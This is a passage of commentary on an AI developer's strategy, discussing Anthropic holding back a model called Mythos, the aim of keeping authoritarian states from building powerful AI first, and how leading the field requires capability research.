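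Anthropic held back Mythos and lost part of its lead as a result, which is some evidence for his account. But he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he does favour winning the race between countries. And because a developer has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, his strategy requires much of the same capability research as trying to win.
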